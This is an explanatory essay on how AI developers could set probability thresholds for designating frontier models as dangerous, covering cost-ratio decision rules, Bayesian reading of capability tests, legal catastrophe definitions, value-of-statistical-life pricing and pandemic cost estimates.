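# Putting a price on catastrophic harm to set thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities

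## From a harm estimate to a decision threshold

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as guiding a novice towards a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. A dangerous capability designation is the decision to treat a model as having such an ability. It triggers safeguards or restrictions, which cost money and keep useful features from people who would have used them well. The tests are rarely conclusive, so someone has to decide how much evidence of danger is enough. One way is to estimate the dollar cost of each mistake, clearing a dangerous model or restricting a safe one. The ratio of the two costs determines how probable danger must be before restricting the model costs less on average than clearing it.

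OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets requirements for models at two capability levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release and tight security during development. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. In the April 2025 text, OpenAI commits to halt further development of such a model until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject.

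OpenAI first used the Critical level in 2026. On August 7, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model, and was pausing some work. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. OpenAI designated the model Critical on September 1, in *Path to Astra*. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that the company still planned a broad release, but that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI therefore accepted delays more than three weeks before it was confident that the model was dangerous. Whether that was sensible depends on how much harm could have resulted if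 it had not slowed down and the model had proved dangerous.

### The two errors and the rule

A false negative is a dangerous model that the company fails to designate. A false positive is a harmless model that it designates anyway.

Let C be the cost of restricting the model in delay, lost uses, and extra computing and staff time. In the simple version of the rule, society bears C whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. Let H be the extra harm a dangerous model would cause if nobody restricted it, and let B be the part of H that restriction averts. There are four possible outcomes, since the model may or may not be dangerous and may or may not be restricted.

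| | The model is dangerous | The model is not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Designate | C + H − B | C |
| Do not designate | H | 0 |

Now let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. Designating costs C + p(H − B) on average, and not designating costs pH. Take pH away from both, and designating is cheaper whenever p × B is greater than C. The designation threshold, written p*, is the point where the two are equal:

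p* = C/B

Harm that gets past the safeguards has dropped out, because it happens either way.

The same result follows from the cost ratio, R, which is the net cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a false positive. In the first column of the table, failing to designate costs B − C more than designating. C is subtracted because the company saved the cost of the restriction. In the second column, designating costs C more than leaving the model alone. So R = (B − C)/C = B/C − 1, and p* = 1/(1 + R).

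Suppose restricting a dangerous model averts harm worth 20 times the cost of the restriction. Then B/C is 20, R is 19 and p* is 5%. If 20 models each have a 5% chance of being dangerous, on average one is dangerous and 19 are harmless. Restricting all 20 breaks even, because the harm averted by restricting the dangerous one equals the cost of all 20 restrictions. If B is smaller than C, the threshold is above 100%, and restriction costs more than the harm it averts even for a model known to be dangerous.

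The rule can also be used in reverse, to find the R that a company's standard of evidence implies. A company that designates a model only when danger is more likely than not has a threshold of 50%, which makes sense only if R is 1, meaning the two errors are equally bad. A company that designates a model unless it is 99% sure the model is safe is acting as if R were 99. OpenAI has leaned towards caution. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on legal compliance, reports that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The document gives no number for "rule out", so the implied R is unknown.

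This mathematics is not specific to AI. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Charles Elkan, 2001) gives the general formula for any classifier whose two kinds of error have different costs. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the 1950s and psychologists later adopted, has an equivalent rule for deciding when a faint signal is strong enough to act on.

### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

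B is the added expected harm per year, multiplied by the number of years until someone corrects the mistake and by the share of the harm that safeguards prevent.

For the first of these, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the yearly number of attack attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage from a success. It does this for each route an attacker could take, with and without the AI model, and adds up the differences. Only the difference counts, because harm that attackers would have done anyway is no reason to restrict a model.

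The number of years matters because a company can correct a false negative by designating the model late, and because defenders adapt. Late designation does much less good once the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), since it cannot take them back. The share of harm prevented depends on how good the safeguards are and on other developers. If a rival offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, restricting this one prevents less harm. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that case, but only if it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival, and does not meaningfully increase overall risk.

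In an invented example, a dangerous model would create a 1% chance per year of an attack that costs $1 trillion, so the added expected harm is $10 billion a year. The mistake would last two and a half years, and safeguards would prevent 80% of the harm. B is then $10 billion × 2.5 × 0.8, or $20 billion. If restriction costs $1 billion, the threshold is again 5%.

The example involves two probabilities, the chance p that the model has the capability and the 1% chance per year that a catastrophe follows if it does. B already includes the 1%, so only p should be compared with the 5% threshold. If testers put p at 30%, the comparison strongly favours designation. Multiplying 30% by 1% and comparing the result, 0.3%, with the threshold would count the 1% twice and wrongly leave the model undesignated. The opposite error is to use the full trillion dollars as B, as if the attack were certain. That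 lowers the threshold to 0.1% and would lead the company to restrict nearly everything.

I suspect some disagreements arise simply because one person calls the risk "tiny", meaning the attack, while another calls it "substantial", meaning the capability.

### What a test result adds

Testers don't observe p. They start with some prior belief and update it on results, and the rule is easiest to apply in odds. A probability above 1/(1 + R) is the same thing as odds above 1/R. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a dangerous model produces the result than a harmless one does. So the company should designate when

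prior odds × likelihood ratio > 1/R

Suppose a model passes a test by showing the worrying skill, and 80% of dangerous models pass but only 20% of harmless ones do. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If a model has a 2% prior probability of being dangerous, a pass raises the odds from 1:49 to 4:49, a probability of about 7.5%. With R still at 19, that is above the threshold, although the model is still very probably harmless.

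A fail has a likelihood ratio of one quarter, so it lowers a 30% prior only to about 10%, and the company should designate the model whatever the result. This test can change the decision only when the prior is between roughly 1.3% and 17%, so there is no reason to run it for this purpose outside that range.

An easy test is more useful when the prior is high. If 99% of dangerous models and half of harmless models pass, a pass is weak evidence of danger, but a fail has a likelihood ratio of 0.02 and lowers the 30% model's probability of being dangerous to below 1%. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that some of its evaluations can help rule out a capability, but that passing them does not establish that a model has it. As models improve, they pass all the easy tests, and the company loses a simple way to clear them. If the threshold is low, being unable to rule out the capability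 may then be enough to designate a model.

### How much harm counts as catastrophic

Legislatures and companies have put numbers on the harms they worry about. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier draft of the bill set the bar at more than 100 people, according to another Assembly analysis.

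Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the original threshold in New York's law as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, and enforcement starts on January 1, 2027. The amended definition, which the law firm Wiley quotes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, uses the same numbers as California's law.

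The bill text from the New York State Senate does not count a fall in share prices as property damage. Harm counts only if it results from the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that a human criminal directs with a model's help therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however expensive it is. Large developers must publish how they set their own capability thresholds, but the bill does not specify how sure they must be that a model has crossed one.

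OpenAI sets a far higher bar in its Preparedness Framework, which counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Its Frontier Governance Framework uses the lower legal level, worded as more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. When it published that document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The definition of severe harm may change, though, because Constantin (2026) reported on August 18, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

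All of these figures are sizes of a disaster, while B is an average over years in which the disaster mostly doesn't happen. Anterola and colleagues warn about this mismatch in their own work, where the harm estimates are yearly totals but the $1 billion in SB 53 is for one incident. If we change only the size of the attack in the invented example, a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion event makes B only $20 million, so a restriction that costs $1 billion could never pay for itself. With a $200 billion event, near the bottom of OpenAI's range, B is $4 billion and the threshold is 25%. A harm level in a statute therefore can't settle when to restrict a model without a probability and a cost.

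### Why developers state capabilities and not amounts of risk

Other dangerous industries specify how much risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation guidance, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. These are risk thresholds, which limit how likely a harm of a given size may be. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.

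Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle, because a capability matters for the harm it might lead to and a company that sets its risk tolerance beforehand has less room to talk itself into a release. But they worry that nobody can estimate the risks reliably yet. So they recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise says capability thresholds are popular because they are easier to measure.

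Companies have mostly skipped the first step. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies, and every one got less than 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many use words like "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. Google DeepMind comes closer than most to a risk threshold for cyberattacks because its policy refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", but it doesn't quantify "severe" there. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

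A capability threshold such as "can meaningfully help a novice" describes the line, and the designation threshold p* is how confident the company must be that the model has crossed it. Calculating p* requires B, however, and B requires the kind of risk estimate that Koessler and colleagues distrust. They also note that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Companies have the same incentive here, because the developer bears much of C itself while strangers bear most of the harm. A developer that counted only its own losses would therefore arrive at a much higher p* than society should want. This seems to me the best argument for Koessler and colleagues' view that regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limits.

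Holden Karnofsky thinks it is reasonable to set thresholds before anyone has done a careful cost-benefit calculation. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six "tripwires", capabilities that should trigger strong and possibly costly safeguards. In principle, the safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications, so B must exceed C in the notation above. Karnofsky uses informal estimates and conversations with experts to look for threats with a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. He doesn't try to show in detail that the safeguards would meet the cost-benefit test.

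Karnofsky argues that AI companies aren't waiting for a full cost-benefit analysis before building bigger systems, so they shouldn't wait for one before committing to safeguards. A thorough analysis could take years, and the risks might be harder to prevent by then. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI.

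I find the argument convincing as a reason to start with rough numbers, but much less convincing as support for any particular tripwire. A badly placed tripwire still costs C each time it triggers unnecessarily. Karnofsky more or less grants this. He expects that further analysis could remove some of his candidates, and he considers the case for very high damages weaker for his two cyber tripwires than for some of the others. But rough numbers are often good enough. If B in the invented example were wrong by a factor of four in either direction, the threshold would lie somewhere between 1.25% and 20%, and a company that put p at 40% would be above it anywhere in that range.

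## Pricing deaths with the value of a statistical life

The calculation measures B, the harm that restriction averts, in dollars. An AI-assisted attack could kill people as well as destroy property, so a single total has to include a price for deaths. The usual price is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total people pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. US agencies have used it for decades to judge whether safety rules are worth their cost.

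A web page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, has the standard example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to cut their own chance of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. If they all get the reduction, one fewer of them should die that year. Together they would pay $100 × 100,000, or $10 million, to prevent that one death. In general,

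VSL = payment per person / reduction in each person's risk

which here is $100 / 0.00001.

Nobody knows in advance which of the 100,000 people would have died. EPA points out that the $10 million is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. To avoid that misunderstanding, the agency once proposed quoting a price per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A VSL of $10 million equals $10 per micro-risk.

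### Wages and surveys

Economists mostly infer what people will pay for safety from the jobs they take. If two jobs are alike except that one kills an extra 1 worker in 10,000 each year and pays $1,000 a year more, workers who take the riskier job are accepting $1,000 for that extra risk. This implies a value of a statistical life of $10 million. Economists can also use purchases, and *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) gives safer cars and bike helmets as examples.

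Real jobs differ in more than danger, so economists use statistical models to separate the pay for danger from the pay for education, experience and other factors. The main source of bias is factors the models leave out. If dangerous jobs are also dirty or have bad hours, some of the extra pay is for those conditions, and the estimated VSL is too high. If the people who take dangerous jobs mind danger less than others do, the estimate is too low for everyone else. The method also assumes that workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are.

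Surveys are more flexible because a researcher can ask about any risk, including ones that no employer pays people to take. The main bias is that people tend to promise more than they would really pay, because the money is imaginary. They also struggle with tiny probabilities. Someone who offers $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 may offer barely more to remove a risk twice as large, so the implied VSL is $10 million from the first question and about $5 million from the second.

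Hubbell and Krupnick cite a 2025 review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that covers 277 studies of the value of a statistical life in 49 countries, but an agency's own estimate can rest on far fewer. EPA based its current guidance on 26 studies that it had assembled by 1997, of which 21 used wage data and five used surveys. Its first guidance, in 1983, gave a range of $0.7 million to $12.9 million in 2001 dollars.

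### The official values

Two US departments updated their values of a statistical life in March 2026. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses $14.1 million for deaths in 2026 (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The Daily Beast (2026) reported that the Environmental Protection Agency had been using roughly $11.7 million, which *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*, in Issues in Science and Technology, rounds to $12 million. Some work on AI risk uses about $8.75 million, a 2022 figure from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

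| Source of the value | Dollars per death | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 base year |
| HHS | $14.1 million | 2025 dollars, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million |
| EPA | about $11.7 million | $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated |
| FEMA | about $8.75 million | 2022 figure |
| SB 53, implied by its two limits | $20 million | per death or serious injury |

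The agencies' figures differ partly because they started from different studies and partly because they update differently. Transportation started from $9.1 million for 2012, and HHS from $9.0 million for 2013. Both then adjusted for inflation and for growth in real incomes, on the theory that richer people pay more for safety. *Updating Value per Statistical Life (VSL) Estimates for Inflation* (Robinson, Baxter and Raich, 2021) covers this step for HHS. These adjustments have raised HHS's figure by about 55% since 2013. EPA started from an older, lower figure of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 60% between 2006 and 2025, which by itself would raise that figure to just under $12 million.

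FEMA's figure of $8.75 million is harder to explain by its age, because Transportation was already using $12.5 million for 2022. FEMA is also part of the Department of Homeland Security, whose 2024 memo on its use of VSL links to Transportation's guidance. An AI risk estimate that uses FEMA's figure values each death about 40% lower than Transportation and HHS would today.

The uncertainty that HHS reports in its own estimate is larger than any of these gaps. HHS's high value is more than three times its low value, and its central value began as the midpoint between the lowest and highest estimates in a literature review. The FAA, the aviation regulator within the Department of Transportation, told its analysts in 2024 to test values from $7.9 million to $18.5 million around a central $13.2 million. A price with three significant figures is a convention that agencies keep so that their rules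 are comparable.

Dividing the $1 billion limit in California's SB 53 by its limit of 50 deaths or serious injuries gives $20 million per person, which is about 40% above Transportation's value but within the HHS range. New York's original limits of 100 people or $1 billion implied $10 million. Legislators probably chose round numbers, and a law that counts a serious injury the same as a death wasn't meant to set a dollar value for a life.

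OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Dividing the dollars by the deaths gives very roughly $100 million per death. A cyberattack that did $100 billion in damage would not meet this definition, although at the Department of Transportation's VSL it is as bad as 7,000 deaths. An attack that killed 2,000 people would meet it, although the same VSL values those deaths at only $28 billion. If the official VSL is right, OpenAI's threshold for economic damage is too high relative to its threshold for deaths.

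### Children, old people and years of life

EPA recommends the same value whatever the age of the people at risk. Critics think saving a child does more good than saving someone who would have died soon anyway. In *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles*, Dudley wants valuations to recognize that society will pay more to let an 8-year-old live to 81 than to let an 80-year-old live to 81.

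Analysts can also price years of life instead of whole lives. Kearsley divides the $14.1 million value of a statistical life by the number of years a typical 40-year-old has left, counting later years for less. The average is 40.7 years, which a 3% annual discount reduces to 23.1, so each discounted year is worth $611,000. A 7% discount reduces the total to 13.7 years, worth $1.03 million each. A higher discount rate raises the value of a year because the same $14.1 million is divided among fewer discounted years.

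At the 3% rate, a victim who would have lived another 10 years is valued at about $5.2 million, and one who would have lived another 50 years at about $15.7 million. A disease that killed mostly old people would therefore cost about a third as much per death as one that killed mostly young adults, whereas with a single VSL the cost per death would be the same.

The evidence for any specific age adjustment is weak. For example, in 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household products, told its analysts to test the effect of giving children twice the adult VSL, or about $26 million, but it withdrew the guidance in February 2026. As its notice in the Federal Register (2026) explains, the doubling rested on only four surveys, of groups such as parents in Milan and in Orlando, Florida, and some of the differences between child and adult values were not statistically significant.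 The surveys covered deaths from cancer, respiratory disease and food poisoning, while the commission mostly tries to prevent other kinds of death. The doubling also implied that a person's VSL halves when they turn 18.

The public also hates adjustments for old people. EPA applied a "senior discount" to people over 65 in a 2003 analysis of air pollution, and the commission's notice quotes two economists who think the outcry has deterred agencies from trying it again.

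Pricing years avoids the sudden jumps of both these adjustments. But it assumes that a year is worth the same at every age, and *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* describes it as a developing approach that needs more research on that assumption. A more practical reason to start with a single VSL for a designation decision is that analysts don't know which attack a dangerous model would assist, so they can't know how old the victims would be. An analyst with a specific disease in mind can price years as a check, and should expect the answer to change by a factor of two or three.

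### Deaths in poorer countries

Income makes a much bigger difference. People with less money pay less for everything, including safety, so studies in poor countries find lower values. To transfer a US value to another country, economists usually multiply it by a power of the income ratio:

VSL abroad = US VSL × (income abroad / US income)^e

The exponent e is the income elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. HHS uses 1.0 to project its VSL as Americans get richer. In a 2003 review of wage studies from around the world, the economists Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy estimated 0.5 to 0.6. Some guidance for poor countries uses 1.5, because people who can barely afford food have little left to spend on small reductions in risk.

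For a country with a tenth of US income, $14.1 million becomes about $4.5 million with an elasticity of 0.5, $1.4 million with an elasticity of 1.0, and about $450,000 with an elasticity of 1.5.

Suppose an attack kills a million people, of whom 50,000 live in the United States and the rest in countries with a tenth of its income. If every death counts at the US value, the total is $14.1 trillion. With an elasticity of 1.0 it is $2 trillion, and with 1.5 it is $1.1 trillion. So the choice of how to adjust for income can change B by a factor of seven or more, while switching from FEMA's value to Transportation's changes it by a factor of 1.6. Anyone who applies a US value to a worldwide death toll has chosen not to adjust for income, even if they don't mention it.

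There is a reasonable argument for adjusting the VSL for income when people pay for their own protection, but it doesn't carry over well to AI. If a poor country's government spent $14 million of its own money to prevent each expected death, its people would get far more safety than they want and far less food, schooling and medicine. Using a lower VSL avoids that. The cost of restricting an AI model, however, falls mainly on the developer and its customers, many of them in rich countries, while the deaths could happen anywhere. People in poor countries would not be paying for most of their own protection, so their low VSL would just allow a company to expose them to more danger before it has to act.

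US agencies don't adjust the VSL for income consistently. They raise it each year because average American income is rising, but EPA applies one figure to rich and poor Americans alike. Doing the same worldwide would mean using one value for everyone, either the US value, which gives the highest total, or a lower one based on average world income. Either seems easier to defend for an AI catastrophe than pricing each victim by nationality, but the two lead to very different totals.

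### Treating an uncertain value as zero

In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing two air pollutants, ozone and fine particles. It announced the change in its economic analysis of a rule for combustion turbines, which burn fuel to generate power (EPA, 2026). Its stated reason was uncertainty about how exposure affects health, how to value deaths, and whether very low concentrations do any harm. The agency said its past estimates had given the public a "false sense of precision". It also criticized its own shortcut of multiplying tons of pollution by an average dollar benefit per ton, which ignores where the pollution goes and who breathes it. EPA will keep counting tons of emissions and says it will return to dollar values once it is confident enough in the modelling.

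EPA did put a dollar value on the costs, estimating that the rule would save industry between $34 million and $87 million by 2032, at a 3% discount rate. Those figures are uncertain too. EPA says it probably overestimated the cost per affected turbine, because it lacked data on cheaper pollution controls for smaller turbines and used the price of a more expensive kind.

Hubbell and Krupnick, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, object to this double standard. They point out that the analysis has only six lines on uncertainty in the costs and does not quantify it. They also reject the claim that EPA used to hide its uncertainty about benefits. For decades, they say, the agency has published confidence ranges and tested how the results change under other assumptions, and outside scientific panels have repeatedly reviewed its methods. Hubbell is not neutral, since he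 led the EPA team that built the agency's software for estimating benefits, but EPA's own document shows that the point about costs is correct.

When EPA leaves out a benefit's dollar value, the effect on a comparison of dollars is the same as if it had set the value at zero. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026), which introduces a series of essays on the change, describes EPA as in effect giving the benefits no monetary value. Hubbell and Krupnick expect this to bias the agency towards rules that are too weak, because preventing deaths is often the largest benefit.

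In 2024 the EPA tightened its national limit on fine particles and expected this to prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and yield up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032. At $10 million per death, preventing 4,500 deaths is worth $45 billion, which is nearly all of the estimated benefit. Without a price on deaths, the limit would appear to have costs and almost no benefits.

For the turbine rule, the zero may have mattered less than the coverage suggested. EPA estimates that the rule will leave total emissions of nitrogen oxides by 2032 between 765 tons lower and 220 tons higher than under the old standard, so the health effect could be good or bad. The missing number matters more when comparing the rule with the stricter version EPA proposed in 2024, because the final analysis doesn't show what the public lost when the agency weakened it. EPA has since left health benefits out of other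 decisions, including a proposal on sterilization plants that emit a known carcinogen, according to Issues in Science and Technology. The sums can be far larger than in the turbine rule. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from November 2026, estimates the added air-pollution harm from repealing standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion.

Even some critics of EPA's old estimates think this was the wrong fix. Dudley, who directs a centre for regulatory studies at George Washington University, believes the agency used to exaggerate the benefits of reducing fine particles, but says in an essay in The Regulatory Review (2026) that the solution can't be to stop counting those benefits altogether.

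The temptation to leave out uncertain harms is greater with AI. The evidence on fine particles includes a study of 68.5 million people on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, and nothing comparable exists for AI-assisted attacks. A company that left out every harm as uncertain as those from fine particles would leave out nearly all the harms from AI-assisted attacks. B would then be close to zero, and no evidence about a model's capabilities could justify restricting it. Even the lowest value in the HHS range, $6.6 million per death, is a far better guess than zero.

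### From one death to three million

VSL estimates come from people's job choices and survey answers about small risks to themselves. It isn't obvious that multiplying a VSL by the number of deaths is a legitimate way to price the events AI developers worry about, which could kill thousands or millions of people at once.

The totals become strange for large death tolls because they can exceed everything the country produces in a year. One percent of Americans is about 3.4 million people, and at $10 million each their deaths come to $34 trillion, or about $48 trillion at the Department of Transportation's value. US gross domestic product was about $31 trillion in 2025.

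A loss can exceed GDP, because people value being alive for more than what they produce. But people couldn't actually pay $34 trillion. That figure implies that someone facing a 1% chance of dying this year would pay $100,000 to remove it, which is more than GDP per person and more than most people earn. As risks grow, people run out of money and can pay less per unit of risk, so simple multiplication overstates their willingness to pay.

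If economists instead ask how much money people would demand to accept a risk, multiplying up from small risks understates the harm of large ones. People's budgets don't limit their answers, and someone who would take $100 for a 1-in-100,000 risk might not take a 50% risk for any sum. This is the right question if people are entitled to their safety rather than having to pay for it. That seems the more natural assumption when a company creates the danger by releasing a product.

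The threshold calculation mostly avoids this problem because B averages over years with and without a disaster. Suppose a dangerous model creates a 1% chance per year of an attack that kills 1% of Americans. Each person's added risk is then 1 in 10,000 per year. At a $10 million VSL, removing that risk is worth $1,000 a year per person, which people can pay, or $340 billion a year for the whole country. EPA says that its regulations typically reduce risks by up to 1 in 1,000 per year, so this risk is well within the range where agencies already use VSL.

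The multiplication fails only when the probability and the death toll are both high. A 10% yearly chance of an attack that kills 10% of the population gives each person a 1% chance of dying from it that year, which raises the $100,000 problem again. A company that believed its model posed this risk would hardly need a cost-benefit analysis to decide that the risk was too high.

VSL leaves out some of the harm because it mostly measures what people will pay to protect themselves. EPA notes that people are often willing to pay more when a policy also protects others, and its standard value doesn't count this separately. Using VSL also means assuming that the rest of society carries on as normal. After a million deaths in a year, hospitals would be overwhelmed, many people would stop going to work, and survivors would have lost several people they loved. An analyst has to add such losses to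 the VSL, but not the victims' lost earnings, which people already take into account when they decide what to pay for their safety.

### Is one disaster worse than many accidents?

Some people think a thousand deaths in one disaster are worse than a thousand in separate accidents. If they are right, analysts should multiply the VSL by a catastrophe premium.

Some regulators have acted as if each death counts for more when many people die at once. Dutch rules for hazardous industrial sites have used a guideline under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely, which treats it as a hundred times as bad. Milder versions also have large effects. If the harm from N deaths grows as N to the power 1.2, each death counts about four times as much in a disaster that kills 1,000 people as it would on its own, and about 16 times as much in one that kills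 a million. So a premium that depends on scale could easily matter more than the whole dispute over the base VSL.

Surveys give little support for a premium like this. In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (1995), Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes studied how much the London Underground should pay to prevent a death, compared with what the government paid on the roads. Using group discussions and a survey, they asked separately about the size of an accident and its setting, and found no significant premium for large accidents. People did value preventing a death on the Underground about 50% more than preventing one on the road, apparently because passengers have less control over their safety and hold the operator responsible for it. The study supports a multiplier of 1 for scale and about 1.5 for setting. An AI-assisted attack resembles an Underground accident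 more than a road accident in these respects, but the 1.5 would apply equally to an attack that killed one person.

In *Valuing Risks of Death from Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (2009), Kip Viscusi asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between policies that would prevent different numbers of deaths from terrorism, natural disasters and traffic accidents. They valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as much as preventing a natural-disaster death, but about the same as preventing a traffic death. The traffic comparison is more relevant because the standard VSL comes from ordinary accidents, mostly at work. That comparison supports no premium for terrorism deaths. However, people face more danger from traffic themselves, which may have raised the value they placed on preventing traffic deaths.

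The best-known support for doubling is *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (2010), which Lisa Robinson, James Hammitt and colleagues wrote to help the Department of Homeland Security evaluate its regulations. They had little direct evidence on terrorism, so they reviewed studies of other risks that people find frightening, involuntary or hard to control. They concluded that such features might as much as double the standard value, and suggested running the analysis with the doubled value to see how much the results change. Doubling is a reasonable upper case for dread and lack of control, but the paper isn't evidence that each death matters more when more people die.

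Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed the wider literature in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2017). They compared one accident that kills many people with the same number of deaths spread across single-death accidents, and found more evidence against an aversion to catastrophes than for it. Their review supports a multiplier of about 1, and some of the studies suggest a lower one.

They also explain why preferring the single disaster isn't necessarily foolish. Suppose 100 people each face a 1% risk of death. If the risks are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one dies. If everyone shares the same fate, there is a 1% chance that all 100 die and a 99% chance that nobody does. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. Someone who most wants everyone to survive will prefer the shared risk, and so will someone who dislikes a few people bearing a loss that the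 others escape. A catastrophe premium overrides both preferences.

The shared risk looks worse as the group approaches a whole society. If 100 people die in a country of millions, others can bury them, raise their children and do their jobs. If most of the country dies, there may be nobody to do this, and future generations may never exist. An analyst can count those losses directly, without putting a higher price on each death.

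Research on how people respond to large numbers suggests, if anything, a discount on each life when more lives are at risk, an effect the psychologist Paul Slovic calls psychic numbing. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Taken literally, these answers mean that each life in the larger group was worth 9% as much as one in the smaller group.

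The 0.09 figure should not serve as a multiplier. The answers imply that a life is worth about $1,100 in one case and $100 in the other, so people were clearly thinking about the proportion of victims saved, not the value of a life. Slovic regards numbing as a failure of feeling that careful reasoning should correct. But the result does weaken the other evidence a little, because if people can't feel the difference between 9,000 deaths and 100,000, a survey could miss a catastrophe premium that they would endorse after more thought.

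None of this research measures how people value several million deaths. A multiplier of 1 is the best-supported starting point, and a multiplier of 2 can serve as a test for attacks that people would especially dread. With the Department of Transportation's value, this gives $14 million to $28 million per death. There is much less evidence for a premium that keeps growing with the death toll, and such a premium is often a stand-in for panic, economic disruption and lost trust. An analyst who raises the VSL for those reasons and then adds economic disruption separately has counted it twice.

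## Estimating the cost of an AI-assisted pandemic

A price per death is only one input to B, the harm that restricting a dangerous model averts. For biological risks, analysts also have to estimate how likely an AI-assisted attack is, how many people it would kill, and what other losses a pandemic would cause. No terrorist has yet started an epidemic with an engineered virus, so analysts base death tolls and economic losses on natural epidemics, mainly COVID-19.

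### What goes into the total

A complete estimate of a pandemic's cost includes deaths, illness among survivors, lost economic output, and lost schooling, which lowers children's later earnings. Most estimates leave out at least one of these.

A well-known estimate of COVID-19's cost to the United States is $16 trillion, which Cutler and Summers calculated in the autumn of 2020 in their appendix to *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*. That is as much as 90% of a year's US GDP, according to the Los Angeles Times' *COVID-19 will cost U.S. $16 trillion, almost a full year's GDP* (2020).

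| Loss | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Fall in official GDP forecasts for 2020 to 2030 between January and July 2020 | $7.6 trillion |
| Deaths | 625,000 deaths × $7 million | $4.4 trillion |
| Lasting illness | 3.2 million survivors of severe disease × one third × 35% of $7 million | $2.6 trillion |
| Anxiety and depression | 79 million adults × $20,000 | $1.6 trillion |

Only about a fifth of the lost output falls in 2020 itself. The rest is a forecast of a slow recovery.

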